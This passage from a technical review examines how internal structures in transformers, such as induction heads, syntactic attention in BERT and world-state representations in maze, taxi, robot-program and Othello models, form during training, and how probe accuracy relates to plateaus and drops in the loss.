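Singh and colleagues compared clamping with the more common approach of analysing checkpoints from an ordinary run. At each checkpoint, they measured how well one part of the circuit worked when they replaced the rest with a perfect version. Copying seemed to emerge abruptly in this analysis, even though it had improved smoothly when clamping made it the only part left to learn. Likewise, if a probe's accuracy jumps between checkpoints, the representation may have been slow to form only because it depended on other parts of the network.

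*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar link in a task so simple that 19 numbers describe how the network changes during training. Three of these numbers make up the induction head, and their growth drives the drop in the loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner.

### Predicting when induction heads form

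Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends mainly on how much text the model sees in each training step. If $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps with 16 sequences per step and about 780 with 512. The second model takes fewer steps, but it has read about 407 million tokens by then, compared with 46 million for the first. The 2.5-to-5-billion-token window is therefore a feature of the way Olsson and colleagues trained their models, and other training settings can move it a long way.

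Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the number of sequences per step from 4 to 512 while keeping the total amount of text fixed, induction heads formed after fewer steps. The final loss on held-out text improved only up to 64 sequences per step and then got worse.

Induction heads do not seem to need a sudden change in the data to appear suddenly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jumped. When the researchers replaced influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential ones from earlier or later, the replacements also helped the heads develop, and did so consistently better than random examples. The heads kept developing even when 95 per cent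 of the examples in that window were masked. The researchers conclude that progress accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three had at least three strong induction heads by 6 to 23 billion tokens. These figures are rough because Xu used about ten checkpoints per model. In Pythia, no head passed the threshold at 1.1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint in the main series was at 6.3 billion. A separate calibration found a head well above the threshold at about 2.1 billion tokens, so the 6 billion figure reflects the spacing of the checkpoints.

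Xu adds two qualifications to the idea of a single phase change. First, attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, develop differently across models. In OLMo, the share of these heads jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after its induction heads had formed. In OLMoE and Pythia, the share rose gradually. Second, the heads that carry out induction change during training. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set were in both. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE initially gave the right token more than 150 times the attention expected by chance, but ended at three times or less. A researcher who tracked only those heads would have concluded that the model had lost the ability to perform induction.

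### How attention becomes a parse

Syntactic attention structure (SAS) also consists of specialised heads, but these link grammatically related words. A dependency parse assigns each word a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "The cat chased small mice", the parent of "small" is "mice", and the parent of "mice" is "chased". BERT is trained without these labels, but some of its heads come to specialise in particular relations, such as those between adjectives and their nouns or verbs and their objects.

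Chen and colleagues turned attention weights into a parse with a simple rule. For word $i$ and head $h$, the predicted parent is the word with the strongest attention link in either direction:

$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_j\, \max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\, \alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

For each grammatical relation, they kept the head that predicted the most parents correctly. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the proportion of words whose parent these heads identify. They measured it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. They trained no classifier, so a rise in UAS can't come from a probe learning grammar itself.

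The researchers tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Since BERT fills in masked words, they masked each token in turn and combined the probabilities.

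They dated each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve, with no threshold:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

### Structure first, then grammar

In all three of Chen and colleagues' training runs, UAS rose sharply as the loss began its steep fall at around step 20,000. They call this the structure onset. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the same drop, before the loss flattened at around step 30,000, and they call this the capabilities onset. So two changes happened during one drop in the loss, first in the attention heads and then in what the model could do.

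The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, well before either onset. Both changes were also abrupt on continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. Five public BERT runs from another team had the same early surge in UAS and a steep initial fall in the loss. In those runs, UAS and BLiMP accuracy both rose within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first.

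Across 25 finished BERT models trained from different seeds, however, UAS had no significant correlation with the loss or with accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark. This could mean that SAS is a by-product of training, or that a model needs a certain amount of it and gains nothing from more. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training to see whether BERT could learn grammar without SAS.

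### Suppressing and promoting SAS

They added a term to the training loss that depends on the attention between grammatically related words:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary loss on masked words, and $D(i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $i$. The score $\gamma(i,j)$ is the sum of the strongest attention any head gives from $i$ to $j$ and the strongest any head gives from $j$ to $i$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and suppresses SAS, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes SAS. The table gives $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ alone, averaged over three runs.

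| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When SAS was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, and grammatical accuracy was still well below normal after 300,000 steps. This is good evidence that BERT needs SAS, or something closely tied to it, to reach its usual grammatical accuracy. The penalty may also have affected some related structure. However, when the researchers moved the structure onset earlier or later, the capabilities onset still came after it.

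Promoting SAS lowered the loss at first but left it much higher later, while the model's grammar was about as good as usual. A well-developed internal structure therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss.

Suppression removed the steep drop from the loss curve, but the curve still had a break, or sharp bend, at about step 6,000, well before the usual structure onset. From there the loss fell smoothly and far more gradually than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this early break to an alternative strategy that uses distant words more and nearby grammar less. The suppressed models got better at predicting a hidden word in long passages first and in shorter ones later, and their attention depended less on how close two words were. The same network, trained on the same text, had a break in its loss curve whether or not SAS formed, so a break alone is not enough to infer that SAS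 has formed.

The two strategies seem to compete. When the researchers stopped suppressing SAS after 3,000 steps, it formed sooner than usual and rose by more. The model had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. When they waited until the alternative strategy was established, UAS never surged. Stopping during the transition, at about step 6,000, produced the worst models on every measure.

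### SAS in other models and with less data

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for both kinds of head in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which predict the next token instead of filling in masked ones. UAS again rose suddenly, and BLiMP accuracy improved afterwards. The prefix-matching score also rose suddenly, and in-context learning then improved. They placed the transition at about 64 million tokens for their small GPT-2 models and 2 billion for Pythia.

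They mainly wanted to know how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. In three of the four reading datasets, the fit was best around when these heads formed and then got worse while the loss kept falling, so the usual loss curve doesn't show the reversal.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examined individual kinds of grammatical test in BLiMP. When a model's accuracy on one kind improved late, attention from the critical word to the earlier word that determines its form changed mainly in a few heads. The heads involved differed between kinds of test, so an average over all of BLiMP can combine several separate changes.

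Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) asked in *Attention Head Specialization* whether SAS depends on the amount of data as well as the length of training. They trained a small version of BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. UAS rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the loss and validation error changed abruptly in the same range.

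They then gave a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention model that has to pick out the one informative token in a sequence of noise. As the number of training sequences $N$ and the number of dimensions per token $D$ grow together, the test error develops a singularity at a critical value of $\alpha = N/D$. The heads begin to specialise in different features at this point, so specialisation in this model is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The derivation relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for this setting, but simulations agree with it. If some features are weaker than others, the heads can learn them one at a time, strongest first.

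A network usually sees new text throughout training, so the number of steps and the amount of data increase together. The structure onset in BERT could therefore depend partly on how much text the network had seen by step 20,000, not only on how long the weights took to change. In Catteau and colleagues' simplified model, the critical amounts of data correspond to points in training at which the heads specialise, but they haven't established the same for BERT.

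### What carries over to world states

In both cases, the loss starts to fall faster at about the same time as a new internal structure starts to form. Grammatical ability appears clearly after SAS. The delay is shorter with induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues always found that models became able to recall the right token slightly after the prefix-matching scores jumped.

Syntactic attention structure and induction heads are patterns of attention, not representations of a world state. They determine how information moves between positions, whereas a probe for a world state reads information stored in the activations. Induction heads also work on random tokens, which have no underlying situation to represent. A parse is closer to a world state because it is an unseen structure that constrains which words can occur. But it describes how the words in a sentence relate, not the situation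 the sentence is about, and a high UAS doesn't show that any activation vector encodes the whole parse.

A network may still need several interacting parts to build and use a world state. In a maze task, attention has to move information about the maze's connections to the position where the network selects a route, and later layers have to turn that information into a legal move. If these parts depend on one another as the parts of an induction circuit do, the loss on the affected tokens could plateau and then drop suddenly. The drop might not be visible in the usual training curve, because a drop of 2 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the aggregate loss by only 0.002 nats.

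## Studies that track world-state decodability through training

Only a few studies have measured how well a probe can decode a world state at successive training checkpoints. Most compared the probe's accuracy with the network's task performance, and few compared it with the loss. Task performance can stay flat while the loss falls, and it can jump while the loss falls smoothly. If probe accuracy and task performance rise together, that is therefore only weak evidence of a plateau or sudden drop in the loss at the same time.

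### Comparisons with task performance

Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted their wall probes at checkpoints of two maze networks. The smaller network has about 1.2 million parameters in 6 layers and trained only on corridors without forks. The larger has about 9.6 million in 12 layers and trained on mazes with several forks. (The paper's hyperparameter table appears to swap the two parameter counts, since the widths and depths it lists fit the main text.)

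In the larger network, the probes and maze-solving improved most during the same periods. The smaller network never formed a clear linear representation of the maze. The researchers call the match suggestive but incomplete evidence that the representation contributes to the behaviour. They compared decodability with performance, not with the loss. They also give no rule for deciding when a representation starts to form, and no estimate of how often such periods would match by chance.

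The smaller network may not have needed a map. In a corridor, the only decision is which way to set off, and after that the network has to find the next connected cell. The researchers found an attention head that attends mainly to cells one step from the current one, which would be enough to find the next cell. They also probed only the marker that opens the path, so they would have missed a map spread over several positions. The two networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show why only one of them formed a map.

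Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained many other networks with different settings. Some solved mazes well without a decodable representation of the maze, although the very best networks had one. Good performance is therefore not a reliable sign that the representation has formed.

The training losses of the two networks would also have been hard to compare, because the larger network's loss covered only the path, while the smaller network's also covered the shuffled list of connections. For a corridor with 20 connections, their random order alone adds at least $\ln 20!$, or 42 nats, of unavoidable loss per maze. Knowing which way to set off reduces the loss by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

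In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) measured several parts of a world state separately. They studied networks that predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, destination and turns so far. Earlier researchers had concluded from such a network's outputs that its street map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found a nearly complete map inside it and traced many of its illegal turns to errors in tracking the taxi's position on that map.

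They trained a 48-layer network on random walks for 300,000 steps and measured it at twelve checkpoints to see how these abilities develop. They averaged the network's activation vectors for each intersection and decoded the taxi's position by finding the nearest average. Their main score is the share of intersections that this method identifies correctly in at least 90 per cent of held-out cases. They also tested whether each intersection's direction in the activations favoured exactly the legal moves there, and how accurately the network represented the direction of the goal, where a random direction would be off by 90 degrees on average.

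| Step | Legal moves exactly right | Error in goal direction | Intersections decoded in at least 50% of cases | Intersections decoded in at least 90% of cases | Test rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 80.4% | 21.8% | – |
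| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 100% | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.6% | 95.0% |

Legal moves and goal direction had almost finished improving by step 3,000, when only 22 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the network first groups intersections with the same legal moves, then learns to distinguish those within each group. The share of intersections whose direction was closest to their own group's average rose to 98 per cent by step 10,000, then fell to 89 per cent as individual intersections became more distinct.

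The size of the delay depends on the threshold. Half the intersections met the 90 per cent threshold between steps 5,000 and 10,000, but half met a 50 per cent threshold between steps 1,500 and 3,000. Average accuracy in decoding the position reached 51 per cent by step 1,500, and the legal-move score passed 50 per cent in the same interval between checkpoints. The results therefore support the claim that localization took longer to mature, but not that it started later.

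Beckmann and colleagues describe the rise in decodability as a smooth sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Most of the rise happened in the first tenth of the run, since 95 per cent of intersections met the strict standard by step 30,000. They studied only one training run. They also took every measurement from the layer that worked best in the finished network, so a representation that was in a different layer earlier could seem to form later than it did.

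The network may have learned to use its position after the position became readable. The researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the goal and checked whether the network's next move led from there to the goal. At step 30,000, the edit worked in most cases for 67 per cent of intersections, compared with 88 per cent at the end of training. However, the choice of layer for these edits was also based on the finished network.

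Two tests of whether the network encodes streets showed opposite trends. Between steps 30,000 and 300,000, a probe's accuracy at predicting the next intersection rose from 72 to 83 per cent. In the other test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, supplied a move, and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five whose directions grew most. The success rate fell from 59 to 32 per cent. The researchers trust the probe more because the insertion test supplies only one earlier position, whereas the network normally uses several. Someone who ran only the insertion test might have concluded that the map was deteriorating.

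The share of test rides without an illegal move rose with the strict decoding score. Like other all-or-nothing measures, however, this share can stay low long after individual moves have improved. Beckmann and colleagues compared decodability with this and other behavioural tests, but not with the loss. Once a network knows the legal moves and the direction of the goal, there is little else it can predict about a random walk. Most of the fall in the loss might therefore happen by step 3,000, before most of the precise localization develops. Plotting the loss for the same run would test this.

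*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies a simpler state in the Pythia language models. Each prompt assigns a task to each of several entities, adds distracting tokens, and asks for one entity's task. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted probes at the last token of the question to recover the right answer. With six entities, a random guess among the tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7 per cent of the time.

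Decodability rose over training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Its rank correlation with the training step, which measures how consistently it rose, was 0.89, 1.00 and 0.96 respectively. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, decodability did not rise significantly and ended near chance. The 1-billion-parameter model had 14 checkpoints and the two larger models had 7 each, too few to judge how abrupt the rise was. The rank correlations don't show this either, because seven values that each exceed the last give a correlation of 1 whether they rise evenly or almost all at once.

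In a separate analysis of every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26 to 97 per cent, while the accuracy of the model's answers reached 61 per cent. The researchers estimated that the onsets of the two rises differed by a factor of 1.15 in training steps, but the confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.63, includes 1, so there is no evidence that either came first. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its onset could have been earlier than estimated. This analysis also compared probe accuracy with answer accuracy, not with the loss.

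The prompts state these assignments, so the model has to find and retrieve them but not update them. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried a task in which the contents of boxes change as the text proceeds. Probes recovered the initial contents in 54 to 87 per cent of cases but the current contents in at most 29 per cent. Their results for stated assignments may therefore not apply to world states that the model has to compute.

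### When accuracy hides what the loss would show

At the final checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe recovered the right task in 95 per cent of the trials that the model got wrong. It would be natural to conclude that the information gets lost between the activations and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation $R$ is equal to $Z$, and the network gives the two possible answers the scores

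$$S = (0,\; Z-2)$$

If the right answer is 0, the scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and −2. If it is 1, they are 0 and −1. The first score is always higher, so the network always answers 0 and is right half the time. A probe that reads $R$ is right every time, including when the network is wrong. But the right answer can also be read from the second score, which is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Adding 1.5 to that score would make all of the network's answers correct.

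The same example shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss. Converting the network's scores to probabilities gives an average loss of 0.72 nats. A second network whose scores were always 0 and −1.5 would also be right half the time, but its scores would contain no information about $Z$ and its average loss would be 0.95 nats. If training turned the second network into the first, the loss would fall by 0.23 nats while accuracy stayed at 50 per cent.

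The Pythia results contain signs of such a change. In one set of trials, the right task had the second-highest score in 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 errors at the end of training. The median gap between its score and the winning score shrank from 2.9 to 1.6. The errors at the two checkpoints were not all on the same questions, but many late errors were closer to being right. Accuracy, unlike the loss, counts a near miss the same as a bad miss.

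Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested directly whether the activations held more information than the scores. They fitted one classifier to the activations and another to the scores, and compared them on the model's late errors. The activation classifier was right 14 per cent of the time and the score classifier 18 per cent, so the activations had no detectable advantage. But both results are close to the 17 per cent expected from choosing among the six tasks at random, so this test couldn't have detected much.

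### Comparisons with the loss

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) reports both probe scores and the loss on the tokens that matter most. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to write programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Each training text shows five grids before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The world state is the robot's situation in the grids partway through the program, which never appear in the text.

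The researchers had the network write programs about every 5 per cent of training and recorded its activations, averaged over layers. They ran each program to find the robot's true state after every instruction. Probes then predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The probe score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

Jin and Rinard measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. They divided training into three phases, which they called babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

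| Part of training | Perplexity on the program | Programs that work | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Flat from about 20% onwards | About 10% | Very noisy |
| 50% to 75% | Falls | Rises from 10% to 25% | Reaches its lowest point |
| Last 25% | Keeps falling at the same rate | Rises from 25% to over 90% | Rises steadily |

The perplexity on program tokens plateaued and then fell, but the fall began when the network started generating more varied programs. The probe score rose mainly in the last quarter of training, when the perplexity showed no new change. Dating the world-state representation to the start of the fall would place it well before the probe score began to rise steadily.

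Perplexity over all tokens improved throughout the run, with no sign of the plateau. The ten grids take up 640 tokens and the program only 6 to 10, so the program makes up little more than 1 per cent of each text.

The study formally compares the probe score with the share of programs that work. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between them had an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the type of probe. Two quantities that rise over the same period will usually correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that they began to rise together. Each program is also scored as either working or not, so the share that work can jump while accuracy on single instructions rises gradually.

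The probe score was misleading early in training. About a fifth of the way through, the network responded to every request with the same program, nine instructions to pick up a marker. These instructions never move or turn the robot, so a probe could score well even if the network represented almost nothing about the program's effects. The programs the network generated changed throughout training, so the probe's task changed too. Probing every checkpoint on the same set of programs would avoid this problem.

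Jin and Rinard controlled for the misleading score by swapping the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", rerunning the same programs under the new rules, and fitting new probes to the original activations. If the activations held only a list of the instructions so far, a probe should learn either set of rules equally well. During the babbling phase, probes scored about the same under both sets. By the end of training, linear probes scored 63.2 per cent under the original rules and 57.3 per cent under the swapped ones.

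That gap is small partly because swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a network that encodes the real path also helps a probe find the mirrored one. When the researchers reassigned the meaning of every instruction, the gap for linear probes grew to 10.1 percentage points. Both gaps widened as the share of working programs rose. The late rise in the probe score is therefore not just due to probes learning to run the programs themselves.

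Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, compared a representation directly with the aggregate loss. Their data came from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. This process had three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the hidden state for certain but can assign a probability to each one. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix that gives the chance of each move that emits token $x$, the best updated belief is

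$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this process, an observer starts with a belief of one third for each state. Seeing A changes the beliefs to 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent, and seeing B next changes them to about 36, 59 and 5 per cent. Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence as points in a triangle gives an intricate fractal pattern.

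Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on such sequences and used linear regression to predict the beliefs from its final activations. The predicted points formed the fractal. Across several points in training, the pattern gradually became clearer and the regression error fell. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so regression alone doesn't produce the fractal.

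They also plotted the regression error against the validation loss and found that the two fell together. This gives some evidence about the order of the changes. The regression error would have dropped at a nearly constant high loss if the representation had formed while the loss was still flat, and at a constant low loss if it had formed only after the loss had stopped falling. The joint decline fits neither case well, but the plot leaves out the training step, so it can't show whether the two changed quickly or slowly.

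The aggregate loss is especially informative here because the best prediction for almost every token depends on the current belief. In a maze text or a robot program, only a small share of the tokens depends on the world state. This is therefore the most favourable case for using the loss curve as a marker, but the change was still gradual.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to output the world state itself, which was the arrangement of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles. Some networks learned the arrangement's parity (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce) before they learned the arrangement itself, while others learned both together.

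With three objects there are six arrangements, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats. Knowing the parity rules out half of them and lowers the loss to $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. A network that learns parity first can therefore improve in two stages, while another improves in one on the same task. Changing only the order of the training data could affect which method a network learned. The researchers fitted probes only to fully trained networks, so they compared the loss during training with the accuracy of the outputs, not with decodability. Still, the results show that a world state can correspond to different loss curves in different runs.

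### Why a board square may lower the loss only later

A network may represent something that doesn't help it predict the next token. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second. Remembering it lowers the loss only on the third bit, by $\ln 2$. Their network still represented distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The distances between its representations closely matched those between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) but not those between the next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The full pattern was readable only from all layers together, so probing one layer would have missed it.

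In Othello, too, a disc may have no effect on which moves are legal now but determine whether a move is legal several turns later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls a square useful for the next prediction if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and investigates why networks also learn to represent the other squares.

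Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. For an activation vector at one position and layer, Rofin and colleagues split this gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from that vector's effect on the next prediction. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions, since attention heads at later positions can read it. The shared part comes from all computations that bypass the vector, but it still matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If the network learns to track a square at move 12 because the square matters there, the same weights will tend to track it at move 30, where the square may not matter.

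The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on random games for 5,000 steps and fitted linear probes to the finished network. They then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the activations towards their final values along the probes' directions. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each part's total contribution. A positive number means that the part helped the representation to form.

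| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The next prediction (direct) | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions (pre-cached) | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two contributions were positive. In every layer, probes decoded these squares less accurately than the useful ones, and the gap widened with depth. The researchers calculated the contributions for 16 central squares at every fourth turn, in a single network.

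A simpler experiment shows that the loss at a position may not reflect a representation that forms there. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the network then has to output the token that most often followed "A" among them. Marking every token that comes directly after an "A" helps with this task. Ordinary networks learned to mark these tokens within the random part, where the marks don't help predict the next token. The loss there can't fall below $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, however well the network marks the tokens, so the benefit appears only in the loss on the later answers.

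Rofin and colleagues also used myopic training, which stops errors at later positions from influencing earlier activations through attention. Myopic networks could not learn this task. In small language models trained on children's stories, the loss was 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Probes for most grammatical features worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the training signal from later positions matters far more for some features than for others.

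It would therefore be most informative to compare the decodability of a square on the Othello board with the loss on later moves whose legality depends on that square. Shared weights complicate this, because learning to represent the square may reduce the loss at another point in the game or in a different game. The comparison would also have to account for the number of legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of the game, points out that a loss of 2 nats can be perfect when there are many legal moves and poor when there is only one. In random play with $n$ legal moves, the lowest possible loss is $\ln n$, which is 2.08 nats for eight moves and zero for a forced move. Subtracting this minimum at each position would show how much the network could still reduce its loss.

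No published plot appears to track both the loss and the decodability of an Othello board over training. The best-known studies compare trained networks with untrained ones. In the original Othello work, Li and colleagues found that the network's preferred move was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes work well if they label discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. They too compared a trained network with a randomly initialised one. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) plots probe accuracy by layer in a fully trained network, which reaches 99.4 per cent at layer 5.

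The missing experiment should be fairly easy to run. The exact board and the lowest possible loss are known at every move, and Rofin and colleagues needed only 5,000 steps to train a network that represents the board. *From States to Dynamics* reports that fitting a board probe takes minutes on one graphics processor, so researchers could probe hundreds of checkpoints across several seeds.

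## What forms inside the network during a plateau

Researchers have looked inside networks during plateaus on tasks simpler than Othello, such as adding binary numbers, searching graphs and recalling facts, but nobody has yet tracked a network's representation of an Othello board through a plateau. Many of the simpler tasks have intermediate results that resemble a world state. The carry in an addition, for example, never appears in the text, but the correct output depends on it.

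### How a state can be readable while the loss is flat

A two-number version of the toy model for induction heads shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose the world state is a sign $s$, either +1 or −1, and the network has to output it. An early part of the network writes the signal $sa$ into an activation, and a later part, the readout, multiplies that signal by $b$. The loss is half the squared error:

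$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - sab)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

Let $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.01 and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u)$$

This gives a plateau and then a drop, as in the earlier toy model. A probe reads the activation through Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and predicts the sign. Its prediction is correct with probability $\Phi(a/0.05)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

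| Time | Signal $a$ | Loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 57.9% |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.498 | 84.1% |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.490 | 97.7% |
| 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.405 | over 99.9% |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.125 | over 99.9% |
| 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.005 | over 99.9% |

When $a$ reaches 0.1, the probe is almost always right, but the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. The probe's accuracy depends on how large the signal is compared with the noise, while the loss depends on the product of signal and readout, which is still only 0.01.

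The point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but some nearby points have lower loss. Barez and colleagues describe how training can pass near a series of such points, slowing near each one and speeding up as it leaves. Researchers worked out this theory for simplified linear networks, and its connection to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers is not fully established.

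The model shows that a representation can form before the drop, but not that it must. With noise of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the probe would reach 97.7 per cent only as $a$ approached 1, when the loss was almost zero. If $b$ were fixed at 1 from the start, the loss would already have fallen to 0.405 when $a$ reached 0.1.

### Quiet features in algorithmic tasks

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for this kind of hidden progress in transformers. Their ten tasks were binary addition and multiplication, a nested majority vote, two problems on lists of numbers, and five on graphs. No network saw an example twice, so these plateaus are not grokking. They computed the loss only on the output tokens, so it is a subset loss.

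On six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell abruptly. Individual training runs had similar drops. Before the steep fall, the loss was nearly flat for addition but declined slowly for multiplication and breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of their distance from the start). Finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum produced a plateau for long lists but not for lists of eight numbers.

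The researchers then probed for intermediate quantities that a textbook algorithm would compute. They call a feature quiet if it becomes readable before the loss drops, and loud if it becomes readable during or after the drop.

| Task | Quantity probed | When it became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Carry into each output bit | Before the drop |
| Binary multiplication | Carries in the last step of adding up partial products | Before the drop |
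| Breadth-first search | Points waiting in the search queue | Before the drop |
| Largest sum in a list | Whether the previous number is negative | Before the drop |
| Largest sum in a list | Best sum of a stretch ending at the current number | During or after the drop |
| Choosing activities that do not overlap | Start time belonging to each finish time | During or after the drop |

They fitted separate linear probes for each token position and layer, using 10,000 examples, and compared them with probes on a network of the same design with random weights. On the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, the quiet features became readable at early positions first, so during the plateau a probe might recover the carries at the start of a sum but not at the end.

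Most of the plots compare separately trained networks with increasing computing budgets. They show that a network with too little training to solve the task can still contain these features. A smaller set of plots follows single runs and so shows the order of events within a run. In these plots, too, the quiet features appeared before the loss dropped.

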